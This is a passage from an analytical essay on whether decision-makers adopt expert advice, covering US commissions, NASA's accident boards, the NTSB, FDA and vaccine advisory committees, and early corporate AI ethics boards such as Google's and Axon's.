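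Bush nevertheless ordered the heads of the agencies to explain how they would carry out each proposal, and his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, met with them often to press them. The commission wanted the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to merge its intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions into one service, with the new director of national intelligence controlling its budget. The FBI's director opposed this, but Bush overruled him, and the FBI set up the service within a year. Two accounts of Bush's decision are much better evidence of the commission's influence than a high adoption rate. According to Tama, the White House had not considered changes on this scale before the commission reported, and a senior FBI official agreed that the report had prompted Bush to act.

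Tama concludes from his data that commissions politicians set up to deflect pressure tend to produce more reform than those they set up to change policy.

### How much difference a crisis makes

According to FDD, executive commissions that follow a crisis get about half of their recommendations implemented, while commissions without a crisis generally get around 31 per cent fully adopted. Neither figure appears in the reviews of Tama's book or in his later articles about the research. The size of any gap is uncertain, because one figure counts implementation and the other adoption, and the two groups differ in who created the commissions as well as in whether there was a crisis.

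Tama has published a similar comparison based on whether the members agreed. In Just Security's *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed*, an article about investigating the 2021 attack on the Capitol, he reports that governments adopt about half of the most important recommendations in unanimous reports but only about one-third when members dissent. Roughly two-thirds of commissions are unanimous. If every commission counts equally, the overall rate is therefore about

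(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) ≈ 0.44, or 44 per cent.

Agreement among a commission's members is thus associated with about as large an advantage as a crisis is. But a commission can reach agreement by dropping any recommendation that a member dislikes, and the government may find the remaining ones easy to accept. Tama concedes that getting bland recommendations adopted is no great achievement.

Crises could also change what panels recommend. After a bombing, a panel can ask for thicker walls and more guards, which few people will oppose. A commission in a quiet year may be more likely to propose reorganising departments whose officials see no need for it. Adoption would then rise after a crisis even if officials were no more willing to listen. The FBI's reorganisation shows that crisis commissions can also get difficult recommendations adopted, but a few such cases can't show how much of the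 gap in adoption comes from easier recommendations.

### What the reviewers disputed

Holsti and colleagues admired Tama's book but raised several problems with its measures. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, pointed out that Tama counts a commission as successful if it leads to a new law or policy, even if it does no good. For example, Tama counts Admiral William Crowe's panel as a success because it got more money for embassy security after terrorists bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998. Yet neither the bombings nor the panel made Americans take the wider threat seriously enough to prevent the attacks of 2001.

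Amy Zegart was much more pessimistic than Tama. She studied twelve major reports on intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before those attacks, and found that most called for similar organisational reforms and that the government did little about them. Tama replied that she had counted implementation, a stricter standard than adoption, and that most of the commissions she studied had worked in a period without a major crisis. He defended his own standard by arguing that commissions usually disband before anyone can carry out their proposals, so they can't be responsible for what happens afterwards. That is fair to the commissioners, but a low rate of implementation would still matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on commissions for safety.

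Loch Johnson objected to the ratings. Some commissions had as few as two raters, and the median was six. A commission on terrorism under Paul Bremer scored 3.08, which is odd because the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half. The Aspin–Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, though Johnson thought it had led to many quiet improvements, including closer cooperation between intelligence officers and the people they serve. Johnson had worked for that commission, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

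Glenn Hastedt thought Tama stretched his argument to cover the Iraq Study Group of 2006, whose main proposals Bush rejected. Tama answered that Barack Obama's campaign had deliberately based its plan for leaving Iraq on the group's report, and that Obama later carried out the plan. If so, the advice took effect under the next president, too late to be included in a two-year count.

### Different results from the same crisis

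The Bremer commission and Crowe's panel both followed the embassy bombings. Congress created the Bremer commission to consider terrorism as a whole, while the executive branch created Crowe's panel to investigate the two attacks. Their different results fit Tama's theory, but they don't show whether the creator or the mandate mattered more. Timing may also have mattered, because the Bremer commission reported in 2000, when the shock had probably faded.

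After the September 2001 attacks, the House and Senate intelligence committees held a joint inquiry. It found important failures, but some of its members dissented harshly and its proposals got little public support. The separate 9/11 Commission, made up of five Republicans and five Democrats who no longer held office, reported unanimously in July 2004 and then campaigned for its proposals. Its main proposal, a director of national intelligence, dated back at least to a 1971 report. According to Tama's 2011 *Wilson Quarterly* article, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed it at first, but public support changed the outcome. Congress created the post in 2004 but, after the Defense Department complained, gave it much weaker powers over budgets and staff than the commission wanted.

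The 9/11 Commission had the highest score in Tama's study despite its broad mandate and its creation by Congress. Its members' unity and persistence seem to have made up for these disadvantages. It reported nearly three years after the attacks, so reform can remain possible for longer after a disaster than the usual advice to hurry suggests.

A commission can also succeed without a crisis. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which reported on cybersecurity in March 2020, had a broad mandate from Congress but was not set up in response to a particular disaster. Within two years the government had wholly or partly carried out 58 per cent of the commission's 82 recommendations, according to FDD, which houses its successor project and so is not an independent judge. The commission had written 54 of its recommendations as draft laws, which ran to more than 250 pages. Four of its members sat in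 Congress and four came from the executive branch, including people who would have to carry out the proposals. The commission may have succeeded partly because it had closer ties to government than most.

### Hart–Rudman before and after 11 September

The fairest test of a crisis's effect is to compare what happens to the same recommendation before and after it. A commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, nearly allows that comparison. In January 2001 it warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely in the next 25 years, and proposed a new homeland security agency. The *New York Times* published no articles about the warning at the time. Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, declined a briefing on the recommendations.

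Eight months later terrorists destroyed the World Trade Center. Journalists rediscovered the report within days, and Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify before the committee he chaired, then introduced a bill based on their proposal. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which brought together some 22 organisations and 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama, "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist," according to The Wilson Quarterly.

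This is what the idea of a sense of predicament predicts. The commission had not made its proposal easier to accept in the meantime. If anything, the final department was a larger upheaval than the agency the commission had proposed, which would mainly have combined the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

The commission had also gained credibility because its forecast had come true, and it had a champion in Congress. Tama told his reviewers that Lieberman became keenly interested in the proposal only after the attacks. Separately, a Republican senator had left his party in June 2001, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate and made Lieberman chairman of the committee that held the hearing.

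The White House did not adopt the proposal immediately. In October 2001 Bush set up a small homeland security office inside the White House, which was closer to what another panel, the Gilmore Commission, had recommended the previous December. He proposed a full department only in June 2002, after Lieberman's committee had approved its own bill. Bush almost certainly recognized in the autumn of 2001 that the country faced a serious problem. The attacks led him to look for a remedy, but he first chose the one that disrupted his administration least, and pressure from Congress probably helped change his mind.

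The attacks caused most of these changes, so we can't fully separate the effect of a sense of predicament from the effects of publicity, credibility and political pressure. Still, the case suggests that advice can be useful long after its recipients have ignored it. The commission had a worked-out proposal ready when Kingdon's policy window opened, so Congress did not have to invent one.

### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

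Tama's two-year limit leaves open how long adopted changes last. The history of NASA, the American space agency, can help answer this because two commissions investigated the agency for similar failures seventeen years apart. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the rocket boosters. President Reagan appointed a commission, led by former Secretary of State William Rogers, that met all three of Tama's conditions.

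The Rogers Commission made nine recommendations that June. It told NASA to redesign the joint under independent supervision, bring astronauts into management, and limit launches to a rate its resources could support. It also called for a safety office, independent of the shuttle programme, whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA accepted the recommendations and did not fly another shuttle until September 1988. The redesigned joint caused no accidents in the programme's remaining 23 years.

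The organisational changes lasted less well. NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from Houston to headquarters after Challenger, then moved it back in 1996. Over the 1990s the programme lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power, and NASA handed much of the daily work to a contractor. By the start of 2003 the shuttle had flown 87 consecutive missions without losing a crew, so its managers had little reason to think their methods were failing.

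NASA had a standing committee whose job was to notice this kind of decline, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In the spring of 2002 the panel warned that NASA was putting off improvements to the shuttles and repairs to ageing ground equipment. Richard Blomberg, its former chair, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. He feared that nobody would know when the margin of safety had become too thin, though he did not expect an accident on the next flight or the one after.

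Managers can easily postpone acting on such a warning because it doesn't identify a particular flight to stop. The panel's members also had little job security. The *New York Times* reported in February 2003 that NASA had removed five of the nine. NASA said it wanted new people, while some former members thought the agency was trying to suppress their criticism.

By then Columbia had broken up over Texas, on 1 February, killing another crew of seven. A piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The panel had not predicted this, so NASA could have followed its advice and still lost the shuttle. The panel's more general warning was similar to what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that August. The board found that three problems from before the Challenger accident "had returned to NASA": schedule pressure, a silent safety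 programme and too little concern about unexpected behaviour in the equipment.

Some of this was decay, but NASA had also never fully carried out one of the main recommendations. It had created the safety office, but the investigators found that the office's head lacked direct authority and that safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes and centres they were checking. Like Rogers, the investigators recommended that the office have direct authority over shuttle safety, and they added that it should have its own funds. NASA's change to a part that engineers could test had lasted, but its changes to give somebody the power to delay a launch were incomplete or temporary.

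The investigators listed fifteen recommendations for NASA to complete before it flew the shuttle again, and NASA appointed an outside task group to check its progress. In 2005 the group judged that NASA had fully met twelve of them. One of the three it had not fully met was to stop the tank from shedding debris. NASA launched Discovery that July. A large piece of foam came off the tank and missed the shuttle, and NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year.

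### The duty to respond

After NASA reported to the White House on the Rogers recommendations in 1986 and 1987, it had no continuing legal duty to account for each of them. The Department of Transportation has a stricter obligation to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates air crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The board can't make rules or order changes, but it sends recommendations to regulators, companies, states and others.

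When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law gives the secretary 90 days to answer in writing. The secretary must state whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The answer must include a timetable for any part the department intends to adopt and reasons for any part it refuses. The board publishes both the recommendation and the answer. This duty covers agencies within the department, such as the Federal Aviation Administration. Manufacturers and states have no such duty under this law, although the board asks them to reply too.

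The board then publishes its judgment of the response. While a recommendation is open, its status shows whether the board finds the response acceptable. When the board closes it, the status shows whether the recipient did what the board asked, did something else that the board considers good enough, or failed to act acceptably. Anyone can look up a recommendation and see how long it has been open.

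The board has long reported that recipients act acceptably on more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. That is nearly twice the rough rate for Tama's commissions, but the duty to respond can't explain the whole difference. The board judges the responses itself, accepts alternatives and has no two-year limit, so it can keep a recommendation open for many years while it argues with the recipient. Many of its recommendations concern a single part or procedure, and accepting them doesn't reduce anyone's authority. The rate also includes recipients with no legal duty to respond.

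A regulator can answer a recommendation promptly and still take years to act on it. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 off New York, killing 230 people. That December the National Transportation Safety Board urged the Federal Aviation Administration to require changes that would keep explosive vapour out of tanks, such as filling the empty space with nitrogen, the remedy Bomber Command had demanded in 1943. The FAA did not issue a rule requiring airlines to reduce the danger until 2008.

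The board waited even longer for automatic systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. It first called for them in 1970, after a collision in Connecticut, and repeated the advice after later accidents, but the railways objected to the cost. In September 2008 a commuter train ran through a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress required the systems on major lines the following month, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

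## Health advisory committees and how often their votes are followed, 1976–2026

Health advisers often have to give advice before anyone knows whether there will be a disaster, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board usually gives its advice after an accident. In 1976, for example, American vaccine experts had to judge whether a flu outbreak at one army camp was the start of a pandemic.

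### Swine flu

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections, and one died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in samples from four of the men, including the one who died. The virus was related to the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 had antibodies to the new virus. Further tests brought known cases to 13 and suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, so it was clearly spreading from person to person. But nobody found such spread anywhere else in the world, and even at Fort Dix a more ordinary strain, Victoria, was dominant.

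*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened next. On 10 March the CDC put the evidence to its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The members were formally independent, but David Sencer, the CDC's director, nominated them, supplied their staff and chaired the meeting. He needed an answer quickly because manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and had to order them soon. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not discuss these figures with each other.

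Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what would make officials stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had dismissed stockpiling the day before because a vaccine takes two weeks to protect people, while flu makes them ill within days, and air travellers could carry it across the country before clinics could respond.

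The committee agreed that companies should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) describes this as a recommendation to produce the vaccine but not to administer it. It says Sencer then telephoned the members to find out whether they would oppose vaccinating the whole population, and they agreed to it or at least went along. Sencer remembered calling only to check that no member had changed his mind overnight.

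In a memorandum to his superiors, Sencer called a swine flu epidemic a "strong possibility" and mentioned the deaths of 1918, but did not say how deadly the new virus would be. He listed four options and recommended vaccinating 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976." The committee's estimates had implied a far lower risk. If a pandemic had a 20 per cent chance of occurring and a 20 per cent chance of being as severe as in 1918, the combined chance was 4 per cent. If both chances were 2 per cent, it was 1 in 2,500.

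President Ford discussed the plan with officials on 22 March. One participant remembered thinking that Ford could not refuse, because the memorandum would leak: "That memo's a gun to our head." Ford asked to hear from scientists first. Two days later his staff brought in a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines, but not Alexander. When Ford asked for a show of hands, every hand went up. He then offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts, but nobody came forward. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to hold off vaccinating until the threat was real.

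Ford announced the programme that afternoon. Most of the scientists Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed thought the meeting was staged and Ford had already decided. But Ford seems to have wanted their opinions, and the aide who assembled the group wanted a range of views. The aide expected Salk to find any flaws in the plan, because Sabin, Salk's old opponent, already supported it. Salk instead strongly urged mass vaccination, which relieved the aides in the room.

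Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would be liable for injuries. More than 40 million people had their shots in the next eleven weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. In late November doctors began reporting cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. No swine flu pandemic had appeared when the government suspended the programme on 16 December, and none appeared later.

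*Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* reports that the early data showed about seven times the usual rate of the syndrome. The CDC's figures a few weeks later suggested eleven times the usual rate, but each person's risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, those risks amount to about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

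The programme turned out badly, but it may not have been a bad bet. A 1 in 2,500 chance of a million deaths means 400 expected deaths, whereas vaccinating all 213 million people would have caused about 100. But the government could also have made the vaccine and waited. A stockpile would have harmed nobody while the virus wasn't spreading, and its value in a pandemic depended on how fast clinics could get it to people. Decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Edwin Kilbourne, a flu specialist who advised both the CDC and Ford, still defended immediate vaccination as the best reading of the science available in an unprecedented situation. Even if he was right, the officials had committed to vaccinating everyone without deciding what evidence would change their minds.

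Ford took the advice within days of first hearing it, but he had not been looking for help with flu before Sencer's memorandum arrived, and the advice itself created much of the alarm. His case is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that leaders listen when they feel they are in trouble. The health officials fit that idea better, since they had been holding workshops since 1971 because vaccine had reached the public too late in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Mathews was thinking more about blame, and said later that no government could tell voters after a pandemic that it had judged the odds too low to spend the money.

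In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release vaccine again after Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only available Victoria vaccine was mixed with the swine flu vaccine. He added experts to the committee, chose chairmen from outside the flu field and let the press and public watch. The group advised him to release the vaccine for people at high risk, and he did.

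### Votes on drugs

The best figures on how often a government agrees with its advisers come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medicines and medical devices. It can refer a difficult case to a committee of outside specialists, who sit with representatives of patients and consumers and usually vote in public. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

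Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined the 376 FDA advisory committee meetings between 2008 and 2015 that included a vote. The FDA's final action went against the committee 22 per cent of the time. In three-quarters of these disagreements the agency was stricter than its advisers, for instance by turning down a product they had supported. Disagreement was more common when the committee itself was divided and when the question was about safety. It was not associated with media coverage, members' conflicts of interest or what members of the public said at the meeting.

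Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. They could compare the vote with the outcome in 298 meetings. The FDA acted in line with the vote in 262 of those, or 88 per cent. For new drugs, they measured approvals a year after each vote and again at the end of November 2022.

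| When measured | Approved after a positive vote | Approved after a negative vote | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 8 of 66 (12%) | 73 points |
| 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 63 points |

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers, but much of the apparent strictness was delay. After one year, the agency had not yet approved 22 new drugs that its advisers supported and had approved 8 that they opposed. The FDA was therefore stricter in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73 per cent, almost the same share as Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022, it had failed to approve only 5 drugs after a positive vote and had approved 20 after a negative one.

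Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Companies could produce new evidence during the longer wait, so an approval after a negative vote did not always mean that the agency had overruled its advisers. In three cases the committee voted to delay a decision until more trial results were available. The FDA waited for the results on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, but approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, without waiting.

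### Why the difference is not the effect of the vote

A 63-point gap in approval rates could arise even if the votes had no influence, because the FDA and its committees look at the same trials. Suppose that half of 200 drugs are good, that the committee and the agency each judge a drug correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that the agency never looks at the vote. The committee will support 90 good drugs and 10 bad ones, and the agency will approve 81 of those good drugs and 1 of the bad ones, or 82 per cent in all. The committee will oppose 10 good drugs and 90 bad ones, and the agency will approve 9 of each, or 18 per cent, which makes the gap 64 points.

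This does not show that the real votes have no influence. Daval and colleagues say the FDA may often be convinced by its advisers, but that the advisers may also be predicting what the agency was going to do anyway, or the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA also writes the questions, and their wording varies a good deal. To measure the effect of a vote, researchers would need to know what the agency's reviewers intended before the meeting and count how often they changed their minds afterwards.

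The FDA's rate of 88 per cent is about twice the rate at which governments adopt the main recommendations of Tama's commissions, even though most of the FDA's decisions involved no crisis. This is some evidence against the idea that decision-makers take advice only when they are in trouble. But following a committee vote, like carrying out many of the transportation board's recommendations, requires much less than adopting a commission's recommendations, and the FDA has to rule on each application anyway.

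### Advice the agency did not ask for

Agreement can stay high while an agency asks for less advice. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings that voted on new drugs fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that over half of the drugs the FDA approved in 2010 had gone to a committee first. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased over the last decade* (Craven, 2022) puts the share at 59 per cent in 2011. By 2021 it was 6 per cent.

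Some of this may have innocent explanations. Meetings take a lot of preparation, and the FDA may have become more selective about which drugs need one. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted its work, although it did hold meetings online. The agency did not publish fixed criteria for sending a drug to a committee, so outsiders could not tell whether it was skipping meetings on the easy cases or the awkward ones.

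In 2021 the FDA's vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the FDA authorised the dose without consulting them again. When new evidence led the FDA to approve a drug that a committee had voted against, it rarely reconvened the committee first. Committees voted a second time on a new drug in eight cases, six of them after a negative first vote. They supported the drug in all eight, and the FDA approved it each time.

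*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review published in 2026, interprets these findings to mean that the FDA uses committees to gain legitimacy and avoids them before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. This is possible, but the data cover only meetings and votes, so they can't establish the agency's motives. Whatever the reason, a duty to respond would not help when the FDA does not consult a committee, because it would have no advice to respond to. The researchers proposed that the FDA publish its criteria for consulting a committee so that people could check each decision against them.

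### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement between the FDA and an advisory committee concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail, then reported that a later analysis of one showed a benefit. In November 2020, ten committee members voted that this trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. One was uncertain, and none voted that it could.

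In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on grounds it had not asked the committee to vote on. It reasoned that the drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. Three members of the committee resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the decision probably the worst drug approval in recent American history. Kesselheim also helped count the FDA's meetings and votes, so he was not a detached observer of the agency, though the counts come from public records.

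The approval stood despite the resignations, but the FDA explained it more fully than usual. According to Craven, the agency seldom said why it had approved a drug against its advisers' vote, but this time it responded to the committee's objections in its published review. The researchers wanted it to do so every time. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later came to share the committee's publicly stated doubts after its own review, and decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave the drug up in 2024.

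### The FDA's committees since 2025

The FDA went against its advisory committees in three of seven cases in 2025, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). It approved two drugs that committees had opposed, Zusduri and Blenrep, and rejected one that a committee had supported, SI-6603. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement at 43 per cent, compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024. Seven cases are too few to show a change of policy, because even if the underlying rate had stayed at 16 per cent, three or more disagreements in seven would occur about 9 per cent of the time.

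The small number of meetings is more informative. The FDA held seven in 2025, all before an apparent pause late in the year. It had averaged 12 a year from 2021 to 2024 by the bank's count, which is lower than the researchers' count for the same years. An insider told McKenzie that a hiring freeze had kept the agency from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a May meeting on cancer drugs.

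That summer the FDA also held two "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone treatment for menopause. Critics called them one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group, said it seemed that the organisers "didn't want any real difference of opinion." Leah Rand, a Harvard researcher, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* that the administration had cancelled nearly all the regular meetings and convened panels on its favourite topics with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest. If so, the FDA's use of these panels was close to symbolic, since it could expect them to support what it already wanted.

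The regular committees had also heard mostly from one side in their public sessions. Rand and her colleagues studied 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Among speakers who had taken the drug under review, or whose relatives had, 99 per cent wanted the FDA to approve it, which suggests that people with bad experiences rarely came. Committee members could still vote against the speakers' wishes, and they often voted against drugs.

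Regular meetings had resumed by July 2026, when a committee voted on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. RAPS also reported that FDA staff raised concerns that month about conflicts of interest on a panel about peptides. On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a national search for new committee members, with deadlines in November for the first vacancies. The agency had no permanent head, and on 1 December Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expected this to last for the rest of President Trump's term.

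### The dismissal of the vaccine advisers

The committee that Sencer consulted in 1976 later gained powers that most advisers lack. When the CDC adopts its recommendations, most private insurers have to cover the vaccines without charge. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines the government provides through Vaccines for Children, a programme for children whose families might not be able to afford them. Anyone who controls the committee's membership therefore has considerable influence over who gets vaccinated.

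In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and began appointing his own. He said the old committee had too many conflicts of interest. That September the new members recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In January 2026 the government overhauled the whole childhood vaccine schedule.

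Sencer had also picked his committee, but he chose specialists respected in their field and still needed their agreement before he went to Washington. Kennedy replaced a committee that was likely to oppose him. If his department then followed every vote of the new committee, a count like those in the FDA studies would show perfect agreement.

Medical organisations sued, arguing that the new members were unqualified and that the government had appointed them improperly. In March 2026 a federal judge in Boston blocked most of the appointments, the new committee's votes and the changes to the schedule. In June the government issued a new charter that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), from a medical society among the plaintiffs, describes the committee as unable to meet that autumn.

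The court could stop Kennedy from using advisers it considered unqualified, but its order did not reinstate the previous ones. By late September, federal vaccine recommendations had stopped, according to *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026). The FDA had approved a new Moderna flu vaccine in August for people aged 50 and over. Without a recommendation, private insurers did not have to cover it, and some patients paid for it themselves, according to *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen, so It Cannot Vote for New Shots to Be Free* (Money Talks News).

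Professional societies published their own recommendations instead. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this a necessary "Band-Aid", because the societies lacked the resources to replace a working federal committee. Doctors could follow the societies' advice, but it did not require insurers to cover the care recommended.

The health department was accepting nominations for new committee members until 31 December 2026. Jaxen says the government was appealing only against the block on 13 appointments, and that the committee's next meeting was scheduled for February 2027 (*Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a blog post sympathetic to the administration's vaccine plans).

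## The first AI advisory boards in companies and defence, 2018–2023

The federal law that let the Boston court review Kennedy's choice of vaccine advisers does not cover the advisers a company picks. A company can choose the members of its advisory board, limit what they see, ignore their advice and disband the board. Three technology companies set up boards between 2018 and 2020: Google, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) and Axon, which makes the Taser stun weapon and is the largest American maker of police body cameras. In the same years, the Pentagon and Congress asked outsiders how the armed forces should use AI.

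| Body | Who appointed it | What it could see | Whether it was owed an answer | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (2019) | Google | An internal policy on face recognition, at a planned first meeting | No | Google ended it before it met |
| Axon's AI ethics board (from 2018) | Axon, later with the members' help | Products in development, in confidence | No, but Axon promised to consult it before launching sensitive products | Axon took its advice on face recognition and defied its vote on drones |
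| Defense Innovation Board (AI principles, 2018–2019) | The Pentagon | Defence leaders and technical experts | Only through the annual report that federal law requires | The Pentagon adopted five principles |
| National Security Commission on AI (2018–2021) | The administration and Congress | Officials across the government | Congress later required reports on its military proposals | Congress enacted at least 19 recommendations |
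| Meta's Oversight Board (from 2020) | Meta at first, then jointly with the co-chairs | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Yes, by Meta's own promise | Meta acted on about three-quarters of its recommendations, by a generous count |

### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google's president of global affairs announced an eight-member advisory council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to meet four times that year to discuss issues such as face recognition and fairness, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Google ended the council on 4 April, explaining that it could not "function as we wanted".

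The dispute over Google's AI advisory council was about its members. Nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. According to Common Dreams (2019), the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, also revived an earlier dispute inside Google over military work. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, and others faced demands to explain why they had not.

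Another member, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, thought the council would have been useful. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) wrote that Google wanted the council to "stress test" an internal policy on face recognition and had set aside the whole first meeting for this. Staff told her they had picked people who knew things Google did not, would criticise it forcefully, and would change their minds when they learned something new. She concluded that the policy would now go untested. She may be right, but she was relying on what Google's staff told her, and nobody can know whether the company would have changed the policy.

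Google may have been trying to gain credibility the way a bipartisan commission does, by including people who disagree with each other. But a commission's critics usually can't stop it from meeting, whereas Google depended on the employees who objected to its council. By Cash's test, the council might have been credible, but it lacked legitimacy with those employees.

The journalist Kelsey Piper had a different complaint. In a Vox article quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), she suggested that a better board would publish specific recommendations, and Google would then tell the public whether it had followed them and why. Without such a duty to respond, Google could have held all four meetings, published its summary and never disclosed whether the advice had changed anything.

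### Axon and face recognition

According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon picked the board's initial members, who then suggested and approved those who joined later. By 2019 the board had eleven members, including lawyers, technologists and former police chiefs. Each could receive $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join. In April 2018 some 40 groups wrote to the board that real-time face recognition on body cameras was "categorically unethical".

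Board members signed confidentiality agreements that let them discuss a product only after Axon had made it public. If Axon dropped a product before then, they had to keep what they knew to themselves. Axon probably would not have shown them plans early without this condition, but it meant that the board could not publicly prove some of its most useful work, such as talking the company out of a bad idea. Members reported that Axon had answered every request for information. At first, though, Axon spent so much of the meetings presenting products that members had little time to discuss them, and on one occasion they learned that a product was being developed only shortly before the meeting about it.

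In June 2019 Axon's AI ethics board advised the company not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person. The board did not object to software that only detects faces, which Axon used to help police blur bystanders before releasing footage. Face matching was less accurate for women, young people and people of colour, and a mistake by a police camera could lead to a wrongful stop or more serious harm.

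The board preferred to discuss false positives and false negatives separately instead of giving one figure for accuracy. To see why, suppose cameras scan 10,000 faces, 10 of them on a watch list, and the software misses 10 per cent of the people on the list and wrongly matches 1 per cent of everyone else. It classifies about 99 per cent of the faces correctly, but about 100 of its roughly 109 matches are wrong.

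Axon publicly accepted its outside board's advice on 27 June, the day the board published it. Rick Smith, the chief executive, agreed that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). The company faced no obvious crisis at the time.

Axon also gave up little by making this promise. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product, and body camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning for a whole shift. Politicians were also moving to restrict the technology. EFF, a digital rights group with a staff member on the board, noted that San Francisco had banned city use of face surveillance in May and that a California bill would bar it from police cameras. Axon also limited its promise to the present. Its withdrawal of a new tool for collecting data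 from social media is better evidence of the board's influence, because the company had presumably spent money building it. The members later counted that withdrawal among the board's effects.

### The Taser drone

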